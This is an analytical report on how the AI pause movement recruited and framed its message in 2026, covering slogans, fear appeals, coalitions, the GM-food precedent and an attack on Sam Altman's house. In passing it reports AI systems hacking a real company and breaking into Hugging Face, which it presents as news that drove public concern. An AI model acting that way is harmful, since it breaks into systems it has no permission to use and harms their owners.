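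Some groups were ready to recruit when events made the news. WeMove Europe, an established organisation that campaigns on many subjects, launched the petition *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* in August 2026. The petition opens with the news that a Meta AI system had hacked a real company, which it calls the third such case in a few weeks, and asks the European Union to lead efforts towards a temporary pause on dangerous systems. WeMove Europe could send it to people who had signed its earlier petitions, without relying on them to search for a group.

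PauseAI's leaders had argued for months that a movement must build its capacity before a crisis, because it has little time to take advantage of one. The group had written a first version of a rapid-response system and used it once, when Anthropic released a model with unusual hacking ability in April. It had also trained about 80 people from 15 countries at a conference in Brussels in February, and some of them later founded a Belgian chapter.

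When the crisis came, PauseAI still didn't have enough people to handle it. On the Monday after Coxon's post, Fournes told people in AI safety, in *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, that they had "a matter of days" to act. He asked them to contact journalists and politicians, preferably by volunteering for an existing organisation, to join protests and to speak out online. "We are capacity constrained and need your help," he wrote. PauseAI was recruiting hundreds of people in a week, but a donation had extended its funding only about two months past October, so its staff couldn't be sure of being paid in the new year.

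Events can matter to newcomers simply because they offer somewhere to go. Emma, the bartender who joined Pull the Plug after the two events, told the Guardian that it is easy "to fall into a spiral that it's too late", and that she wanted to show others they needn't feel powerless. Going by her account, alarm alone might have kept her from joining.

People also bring their own worries to a campaign that an event has made easier to notice. The news seems to have made strangers more willing to stop and talk to Joseph Miller when he was handing out flyers in Brixton, but they mostly raised concerns about children's thinking skills and sloppy office work. He heard about AI "killing everyone" more from young people.

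Politicians may react to events in a similar way. Mowshowitz reports that reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had led Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, to take extinction seriously, which shaped his reaction to the events of 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In September he went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six came through the room asking how much time was left and what they should do. If this is typical, a message that seems to have no effect when people read it may still matter a year later. The survey experiments on AI followed people for two months at most, so they would miss such an effect.

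### Genetically modified food in Europe

European campaigners had objected to genetically modified (GM) crops since the 1980s, when most people had never heard of such crops. In March 1996 Britain's government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. The first GM crops reached Europe at about the same time, and in February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly.

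| Country | Opposed GM food, 1996 | Opposed GM food, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 46% | 65% |
| Greece | 51% | 81% |
| Britain | 33% | 51% |

Neither mad cow disease, which spread through feed made from other cattle, nor Dolly had anything to do with GM food. The disease likely affected opinion of GM food by reducing trust in officials, who had called British beef safe and were now saying the same about modified soya. Campaign groups also stepped up their protests in these years, and press coverage grew and became more hostile. Because the scares, protests and coverage coincided, it is impossible to say how much of the rise each one caused.

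The campaigners were ready to use the change in opinion. Environmental groups, consumer organisations, religious groups and farmers opposed GM food together, and Green parties sat in several governments. In 1997 some countries banned crops that the European Union had approved. By the spring of 1999 the major supermarkets had removed GM ingredients from their products, and that June five governments refused to approve any more GM crops. New approvals stopped for about three years. In 2018 European farmers still grew GM crops on less than 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million hectares in the United States.

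The parallel is somewhat encouraging for the Pause movement. An incident unrelated to GM crops helped turn opinion against them, and the Hugging Face break-in is much closer to what pause campaigners warn about. The GM campaign also seems not to have needed marches of tens of thousands of people. A few activists dressed as superheroes at the offices of Monsanto, the largest GM seed company, could get newspaper coverage.

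But the campaign won by changing what supermarkets sold and how ministers voted, so the case shows that events can make a small movement powerful but is much weaker evidence about whether they make it bigger. The campaigners also had advantages that the AI pause movement lacks. Shoppers gave up almost nothing by refusing GM food, whereas many people use AI every day and hope for better versions. A single European government could ban a crop, but a pause needs at least the United States and China. Historians also study this case because the campaign succeeded, and many other scares must have faded without changing any law.

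The European campaign took more than three years to go from the mad cow announcement to the halt in approvals, and opinion hardened throughout, whereas Fournes thought he had only days. AI may advance too fast for a three-year campaign, but the European case is a reason to doubt that everything depended on the week after Coxon's post.

### Whether the surge lasted

PauseAI hasn't published weekly sign-ups for October or November, so attendance at protests is the best available evidence. That evidence conflicts from city to city.

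In San Francisco, fewer people protested after the two events than before them. About 400 people joined a Stop the AI Race march on 11 July, before the full extent of the break-in was public, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters at a software conference on 17 September, the week after Coxon's resignation. About 100 came to OpenAI's headquarters on 14 November, according to HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*.

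The three protests differed in timing and focus. The September protest was on a Thursday morning. The July march was on a Saturday and attracted people worried about rents, layoffs and the environment as well as extinction. The November protest had a narrower demand, a treaty between Washington and Beijing to ban superintelligence. Still, if the events had created a lasting crowd of new protesters in San Francisco, some of them should have shown up.

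Berliner Zeitung's *Das könnte das Ende der Menschheit sein* reports about 30 people at a PauseAI rally at the Brandenburg Gate in September and, by the group's own count, about 90 in early November. London's march grew from about 300 people in February to about 1,000 in November, but at the growth rate PauseAI UK had already claimed, it would have reached about 730 without any break-in or resignation. The difference of about 270 is within the error of a crowd estimate.

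Berlin and London have PauseAI chapters with experienced organisers, while a smaller group ran the San Francisco protests, and PauseAI had just split in the US. That fits the idea that recruits stay where someone is ready for them. But this compares only three cities with different organisers, and San Francisco may have run out of willing marchers sooner.

That autumn, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI might pose existential risks, and Donald Trump said he wanted AI companies to police themselves. Someone who marched in November may have been reacting to either of these statements rather than to Coxon.

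The groups still felt understaffed afterwards. On 25 November, eleven weeks after the resignation, Gates wrote that the chance to slow AI down was probably short, that too few people were acting on it, and that grassroots groups needed money within weeks, not months. The September recruits may have drifted away, or the work may have grown faster than the number of people doing it. Around the same time, Wiblin expected further AI incidents to cause more sudden jumps in worry. If a group can't hire an organiser until donors have seen the next incident, it will probably again have too few people to greet newcomers.

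## Slogans, alarm and broad appeal

Once people are paying attention, a campaign has to tell them what it wants, but a banner has room for little more than a demand or a warning. The demand "Pause AI" leaves out which systems should stop, for how long and who would have to agree, so readers have to ask or guess. Readers can also tell from a slogan who belongs to the group, because some phrases make sense only to people who already know the subject.

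| Slogan | Demand or claim | What a stranger has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| "Pause AI" | A temporary halt | Whether it covers the chatbot she uses at work |
| "Pull the plug" | Switching something off | Which machines, and whether anyone would switch them on again |
| "Stop the slop" | Less low-quality text, music and art made with AI | What this has to do with future systems |
| "EXTINCTION=BAD" | A claim that nobody disputes | That the sign is about AI |
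| "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" | A warning, with a demand implied | What "it" is, and how it would kill anyone |

"Pause AI" does fairly well in this comparison, since "pause" implies that the halt would end. The group Pull the Plug wants regulation and citizens' assemblies, which is less than its name suggests. "Stop the slop" may attract people who would be disappointed by a pause, because today's image generators would keep running. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is the title of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI, and "it" means superintelligence.

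The signs at the San Francisco protest of March 2026 were even harder for outsiders to understand. Transformer lists "IT'S SMART ENOUGH", "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER" and "PAUSE IS DEMANDED if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID". To understand the second, a passer-by has to know that GPUs are the chips used to train AI and that the wording parodies a ritual phrase from the novel *Dune*. The third borrows from the OpenAI board's explanation for firing Sam Altman in 2023, though the protesters were standing outside Anthropic. An AI-generated report of the protest came with a picture of a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner, which is probably closer to what most people would expect.

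Private jokes can make a small group enjoyable to belong to, but they may put off everyone else. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a forum post from early 2025, makes a broader version of this complaint about PauseAI. It starts from the idea that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and best of all the first time. If someone's first contact with the risk of extinction is "those crazy fringe protestors", it argues, later and better arguments will have less effect. It therefore recommends that campaigners inform the public first and protest once a crowd is likely to come.

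Organisers replied that large protests grow out of small ones. Another participant, who had helped with protests over internet freedom and a railway station in Germany, remembered large crowds from the start. Others answered that the station protest drew on decades of environmental campaigning. Nobody offered evidence that small protests put people off an issue. PauseAI volunteers who hand out flyers mostly report friendly conversations, but people put off by a strange sign would not have stopped to talk.

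### Accuracy and brevity

In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, the forum user jacobjacob brought together two people who disagree about slogans. Miles makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Both had attended a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office in September 2023, where Miles's sign read "Careful Now" because he wasn't sure what else he fully believed would fit on a sign.

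Miles thought there was at least a 20% chance that a pause would make things worse, so shouting for one felt almost dishonest to him. He also worried that people would take "Pause AI" to mean stopping all AI, including harmless systems that save lives. Elmore answered that a less specific statement can still be true, and that an exact description of the policy would be too hard to take in. She said listeners draw a more general conclusion anyway, that AI is dangerous and there is something to do about it besides building more.

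On Miles's second point, Elmore said she thought she did mean a pause on both developing and deploying AI, because she wanted companies to have to prove their systems were safe. PauseAI Global now asks only for a halt to the most powerful systems. "Pause AI" has therefore covered two different demands, and Miles was right that people could misread it.

The participants tried adding words to the slogan. They considered "PauseAI: but not sure", which one of them called a terrible idea, then "Pause Frontier AI", "Pause AGI" and "Pause God-like AI". Elmore liked the last one but pointed out that some people think an AI could never be like a god. The Meta protest had made her wary of detail. The protesters wanted Meta not to release its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. She had thought this message was simple, but many people misunderstood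 it, and someone on Twitter implied that she was racist for supposedly claiming that foreign companies couldn't build models as good as Meta's.

Her argument depends on what strangers think "Pause AI" means, and an inexpensive survey could settle that. Researchers would show people the two words and ask what the group wants to stop. If most answered "ChatGPT", a longer slogan would be worth using.

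### Tests of slogans on other subjects

Nobody seems to have tested these AI slogans against one another. In the closest test involving AI, described earlier, a one-sentence warning about "the end of humanity" hardly changed support for developing AI. Researchers have tested slogans about American policing more carefully.

After the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, many protesters called on cities to "defund the police". On the political science site Good Authority, Peyton, Vaughn and Huber describe two surveys, each of about 1,000 American adults. In June they asked each person whether they supported one type of protest, chosen at random: "protests against police brutality", "protests by Black Lives Matter" or "protests to defund the police". In July they asked everyone about all three, in random order. Both times, support was about 20 percentage points lower for protests to defund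 the police than for protests against police brutality. Protests by Black Lives Matter were about as popular as those against brutality, so people disliked the demand more than the movement.

Organisers objected that the slogan expressed only half of what they wanted. GenForward's *Defund the Police?* (2021) quotes Asha Ransby-Sporn, a Chicago organiser, who called the slogan "shorthand for a two-part demand" to spend less on the police and more on communities. The second part was more popular in the July survey, where clear majorities wanted social services to help with tasks such as responding to mental health crises, while only a quarter thought the country spent too much on the police.

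Vaughn, Peyton and Huber (2022) found in *Mass support for proposals to reshape policing* that Americans opposed both the slogan "defund the police" and the policy itself. Beliefs about violent protests or the racial make-up of the movement didn't explain the opposition. People disliked the prospect of fewer police officers doing less of their traditional work, so a better slogan for cutting police budgets would not have removed their objection.

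Slogans can still make a difference when people like the policy. Notes on Persuasion's *The Wrong Slogan Can Decrease Support For A Ballot Measure* describes a June 2023 test on 12,669 likely voters. The ballot measure would send mental health workers instead of police to some emergency calls. Each group read the same short case for it with a different opening slogan, and a control group read none.

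| Opening slogan | Change in support, from 68% without a message |
|---|---|
| The police "can't do it alone" | Up 4 points |
| "Treatment, not trauma" and "Fully fund public safety" | Second and third, close together |
| "Care, not criminalization" | About half the gain of those two |
| "Care, not cops" | Down 2.5 points |

If the pollster divided people evenly among the versions, each group had about 1,800 people, and chance alone could produce a difference of roughly three points. The fall for "Care, not cops" could therefore be chance. But when respondents chose between pairs of messages, that slogan, which set the policy against the police, also ranked last. The message about police needing help, which presented the policy as support for them, ranked first.

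"Pause AI" is in a better position than "defund the police", because most Americans already say AI is moving too fast. The comparison suggests that a slogan loses support when it leaves out the popular part of a demand, which for a pause is probably the condition that it lasts until the systems are safe. It also suggests that a demand people like less than the alternative will stay less popular under any name, which matters if voters think safety standards would achieve the same goal. Neither study counted how many people joined anything.

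### Saying extinction plainly

MIRI's leaders put extinction in the title of their book, and others advise ordinary supporters to be as direct. Wiblin's article for 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on careers that do good, tells readers who fear extinction or losing control of AI to say so when they write to politicians, "so you don't get lumped in with broader concerns about AI". A representative who gets a letter about "the dangers of AI" could reply in good faith that she has backed a bill on fake images, but that reply wouldn't address a constituent's fear that AI will kill everyone.

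Miles gave another reason for keeping to one warning. Opponents can answer the weakest of three claims and appear to have won, but they have to either answer a single strong claim or ignore it. He also thought that arguments that would apply equally to the internet make the case about superintelligence easier to dismiss, because people remember that earlier worries about technology mostly came to little. Elmore disagreed, saying she knew of no evidence that mentioning other reasons weakens people's will to deal with the risk of extinction. She thought there were many good reasons for a pause.

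*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* argues that the danger is hard to grasp because most people think of AI as chatbots, and it takes a lot of knowledge to get from "this funny thing stuck in a dialog window" to the end of humanity. This is a more useful diagnosis than the common objection that the warning sounds like science fiction. The post suggests that the public can understand the danger once they learn a few facts, such as that nobody fully knows how the systems work. It points out that people had no trouble taking a 3% chance of an asteroid strike seriously. But people already know how an asteroid could kill them, while "Everyone dies" doesn't explain how AI would, and a banner has no room for the explanation.

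A campaigner who had researched how to communicate the risk replied to the post. He reported that a leading AI professor speaking on a trusted news outlet seemed to work best, and that longer items had more effect. If so, a slogan is a poor place to put the argument about extinction, and the plain approach suits letters, interviews and books better than signs. The surge in PauseAI's sign-ups after Coxon's resignation is consistent with this, since he named extinction in a long thread and in television interviews.

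### Starting with what people already see

PauseAI Global takes a gentler approach in its guide for spokespeople, which covers any audience "from a journalist to a neighbour". The guide tells them to begin with AI that people have already encountered, such as systems that write emails, make pictures or replace customer service staff, rather than with science fiction. They should then explain that companies are building far more powerful systems, that AI systems improve every few months, that superintelligence may be less than ten years away and that nobody knows how to make it safe.

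The guide recommends citing AI companies' own predictions. That may work less well than PauseAI hopes, since warnings from company heads did not convince the conservatives in Engagious' first focus groups.

A spokesperson could also lose potential supporters by opening with AI writing emails and adding "this is just the beginning." A reader of *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* described people whose managers make them use AI tools that don't work and then blame them for the results. Their anger about AI ought to make them easy to recruit, but anyone who tells them that AI is improving fast sounds to them like their boss. The spokesperson might do better to ask what AI is like at their work and listen before explaining anything.

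People who join because of a familiar harm may also want something other than a pause, as the data centre campaigns suggest. The pause campaign then has to persuade them again or change its demands. PauseAI responds by repeating one demand everywhere. According to da Rui and Fournes, its global office can bar a national group from using the PauseAI name if the group departs from the shared positions.

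### Coalitions of people with different grievances

A third approach is to invite everyone who wants AI to slow down, whatever their reason. PauseAI US's members include people worried about copyright, actors who want to control digital copies of themselves, climate campaigners and people who fear extinction. The group argues that members don't have to agree on which danger matters most, because halting the development of more powerful models would help with all of them.

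A pause would address only some of the public's objections to AI. It would slow the replacement of workers and reduce demand for new data centres, but it would do nothing about the models companies have already trained on artists' work, which many artists are angry about.

Transformer's account of the London march in February 2026 shows how much the members of such a coalition can differ. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because they thought AI was stealing their work, and one had sewn a flag that called it "the thief of everything". A musician wanted a licensing system that would allow only legitimate uses. Many people mentioned water and data centres, and a lecturer who had won a court case against Apple spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta's office, the crowd shouted "no" when asked whether it trusted technology companies with its jobs,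 data and children. Fournes told the marchers that they had all reached the same conclusion, to "slow down".

"Slow down" is weaker than "pause" and too vague for any government to know which law to pass. Da Rui and Fournes rely on sociologist Charles Tilly's model, in which politicians judge a movement by its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. The February march was PauseAI's largest up to then, so it helped with numbers, but it can't have done much for unity. By the end of the year, PauseAI and Pull the Plug were holding separate London marches two weeks apart.

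A much larger coalition formed in the United States. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of the teachers' and actors' unions, evangelical leaders, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, PauseAI and ControlAI. Hardin (2026) explains in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that the coalition wrote it during several in-person workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The declaration's 33 principles range from labels on AI-generated content to criminal penalties for executives.

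One of the principles, close to the Pause movement's demand, would prohibit superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. In the institute's poll of 1,004 likely voters, 69% agreed and 9% disagreed, but the question encouraged agreement. The principle is also one of 33, so a politician could adopt most of the declaration and ignore the part that PauseAI cares about.

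Some opponents of PauseAI see this as a general danger of broad alliances. One critic in the forum discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* predicted that a coalition would end up with rules about image generators, or rules that strengthen the largest companies by making independent research harder. A supporter replied that safety rules achieve little unless they include a pause when AI crosses a danger line, which is a reason to keep the pause in any joint list of demands.

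The declaration's positive name may be an advantage. *What happens after we stop AI*, a forum post, argues that "Stop AI" can rally only limited support because it offers people just a slower decline, while voters want to hear that they can have good things. "Pro-human" at least names something to support. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) quotes a supporter who spoke of AI's "incredible opportunities to help humanity flourish". Nobody has tested whether a positive message like this recruits more people than a warning.

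The list of endorsers probably impresses politicians more than it does the public. Notes on Persuasion summarises a study by Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz, who found that Americans were only about ten percentage points more likely to call a liberal interest group liberal than to call a conservative one liberal, and that about 40% didn't know. So most people can't tell from a list of organisations that left and right agree on something, though many would recognise Bannon and Rice as an odd pair.

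The institute also planned to spend up to $8 million on a campaign called Protect What's Human, with advertisements in five states. That is more than 13 times what PauseAI Global had spent in three years. If this spending gets the coalition's message to voters first, they may know its broad demands without having heard of a pause.

### Whether tested alarm misleads the public

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the online school DeepLearning.AI, accuses campaigners of manipulation. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them, but he objects to groups that survey the public to find whichever message will turn it against AI. He cites a large British study, probably Social Change Lab's, which found that warnings about extinction had largely failed while messages about warfare and the environment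 worked better. He expects a flood of messages on those two subjects, chosen for their effect.

Ng thinks this does real damage. He thinks data centres are very efficient and that the public believes they are much worse for the environment than they are. He also says that companies which hired too many people during the pandemic now blame AI for their layoffs. He compares the result with nuclear power, where he says oil companies spread fear and the world burned more fossil fuel, causing millions of early deaths. He gives no source for that, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also made people afraid of nuclear power.

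Campaigners can reply that testing a message doesn't make it false. A doctor who knows that smokers respond better to warnings about their children than about themselves can use that knowledge honestly. The industry also pays for persuasion. Ng, who is hardly neutral about rules that would slow AI down, doesn't mention Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI executives and investors that has reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer.

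The reply doesn't cover every case, though. The text that moved beliefs most in the experiments described earlier was about the electricity Google would use if it added AI to every search. A campaigner who repeated that figure as a fact about today's AI would mislead people, and the more persuasive a claim is, the more tempting it is to leave out the condition. Campaigns can also mislead by their choice of subject. Ng is right to object if a group's leaders want a pause because they fear extinction but their leaflets mention only water, since people who join because of the water don't know what they are supporting.

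PauseAI's guide mostly avoids the problem, because the listener hears about superintelligence in the same conversation as the emails. Miles told Elmore he had a related worry, that campaigners who phrase things for effect may forget why and come to believe their own exaggerations. Elmore thought people could switch between persuading others and looking for the truth, and found her friends' fear of contamination rather excessive. A group could guard against both dangers by publishing its tests and stating its main reason on every leaflet, even in small print.

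### How people respond to fear

Most psychological research on fear appeals, messages that use fear to change behaviour, is about health. According to *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, an article on vaccination, the largest review of this research (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) concluded that fear appeals work. They can also make people deny the risk or stop paying attention, and this seems more likely when people think they can't do what the message recommends. *Misinformation lingers in memory* reports that fear appeals seem to work better for one-time actions, such as getting a vaccine, than for repeated ones.

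Most of this research measures only what people think or intend. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports good effects on attitudes, intentions and willingness to tell others. The only study in the review that measured behaviour compared tetanus information with and without a frightening element, and the same proportion of people got vaccinated either way.

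Fear appeals are probably weaker for AI than for vaccination, because a frightened parent can protect her child in an afternoon, while whether emailing a representative about AI protects anyone depends on what thousands of other people do. Sign-up forms and short emails are also one-off actions, whereas volunteering takes many evenings. If the health findings carry over, alarm should be better at getting people onto a mailing list than at keeping a local group going, and it should work better with a specific task attached.

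In two small experiments published in 2011, Feinberg and Willer found that people who strongly believed the world is fair became more sceptical about global warming after a dire message, but not when the message ended with possible solutions. The samples were too small to settle much, but the result is another reason to pair a warning about extinction with the case for a treaty. A sign that says "everyone dies" only implies a solution, which is not to build the AI.

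### What a radical group does for a moderate one

Alarm can also affect how people see the rest of a movement. A movement's more extreme part, its radical flank, might make moderate groups seem reasonable by comparison or make the whole movement look bad. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate.

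In the first experiment, participants read about one animal rights group and then another. For some, the first group held marches and teach-ins. For others, it blocked traffic, poured animal blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence. The researchers also varied the first group's aims, from improving farm conditions to ending all use of animals. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which was moderate.

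People supported the moderate group slightly more when the other group had used radical tactics, by about a seventh of a standard deviation in both experiments. In the climate experiment, willingness to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petition rose by a similar amount, from 48.9 to 53.1. The radical group lost support. In the animal rights experiment, its radical tactics reduced its support by 0.95 points, about four times the 0.24 points that the moderate group gained.

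Radical aims hardly helped the moderate group, and they reduced support for the group that held them even more than radical tactics did. This is a small piece of evidence against PauseAI US's hope that demanding a treaty will make milder measures seem reasonable, though the researchers measured support for groups, not for policies. One participant in the discussion *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* cited the radical flank effect to defend Elmore's harsh judgments of AI company staff, but admitted to not having looked into the research. The experiments tested blockades and more extreme tactics rather than harsh words.

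Simpson and colleagues point out that their design favoured a positive effect, because people read about the two groups one after the other and could easily compare them. In real life, opponents try to link the moderates to the radicals. The groups in the animal rights experiment also had different names, whereas PauseAI and PauseAI US share a name, so a stranger who dislikes something Elmore has posted may well blame Fournes for it.

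### Violence and the dispute over confrontation

Someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's house between three and four in the morning on 10 April 2026. Police arrested the 20-year-old suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that officers found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives, and that he had written online about existential risk earlier in the year. He posted on PauseAI's public chat server as "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in *Dune*. The name probably would not have worried anyone there, because people in that community put *Dune* jokes on protest signs.

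Transformer's article argues that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad movement that could turn people's fear into politics, but one case can't show that. Within two days, police arrested two more people over shots fired at the same house, and they reportedly had no connection with the first suspect. Many of the people who cheered the attack online had no obvious link to the AI safety community, which quickly condemned it. Hostility to AI executives clearly extends well beyond people who fear extinction, so it would persist even if a campaign stopped talking about extinction. Still, it is reasonable to worry that a few people who believe everyone is about to die will feel that anything is justified.

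It is hard to tell how much the attack harmed PauseAI. Volunteers were still applying a few months later, so recruitment hadn't collapsed, but there are no earlier figures for comparison. Da Rui and Fournes consider an association with violence the most dangerous failure they plan for, and reversible only if the group acts fast. Their rule is to publicly disown anyone who advocates violence. Donors may be harder to reassure. One participant in the discussion of the split claimed that SFF, a large AI safety funder, won't fund anything resembling a call for violence, and defines this so broadly that it includes jokes made by fictional characters.

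Elmore's language has caused a similar dispute. She has called for something like the Nuremberg trials for employees of AI companies, including safety researchers. Some participants heard a call for state violence, because the Nuremberg court executed people for crimes that no law had defined beforehand. Others replied that civilised societies hold trials instead of using violence, and that building something that might kill everyone ought to be a crime. Either way, a recruiter would have to explain a lot of legal history before a newcomer felt comfortable. The call for trials also gives researchers inside the companies less reason to help campaigners, who can show politicians the evidence those researchers produce.

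PauseAI Global also distances itself from direct action. Da Rui and Fournes use a scheme by the strategist Bill Moyer, who thought successful movements need ordinary citizens, organisers, reformers inside institutions, and rebels. They see PauseAI as an organiser rather than a rebel. They accept that a movement needs rebels but refuse to ally with any whose tactics they expect to cause harm.

The radical flank experiments give that position some support, because the moderate group gained from tactics it had no part in. Simpson and colleagues suggest that a moderate group can strengthen the effect by openly disowning the radicals. Fournes did this when he criticised direct action like Pull the Plug's stunt at the London industry dinner, but it would have been hard to do on stage at a march the two groups had organised together.
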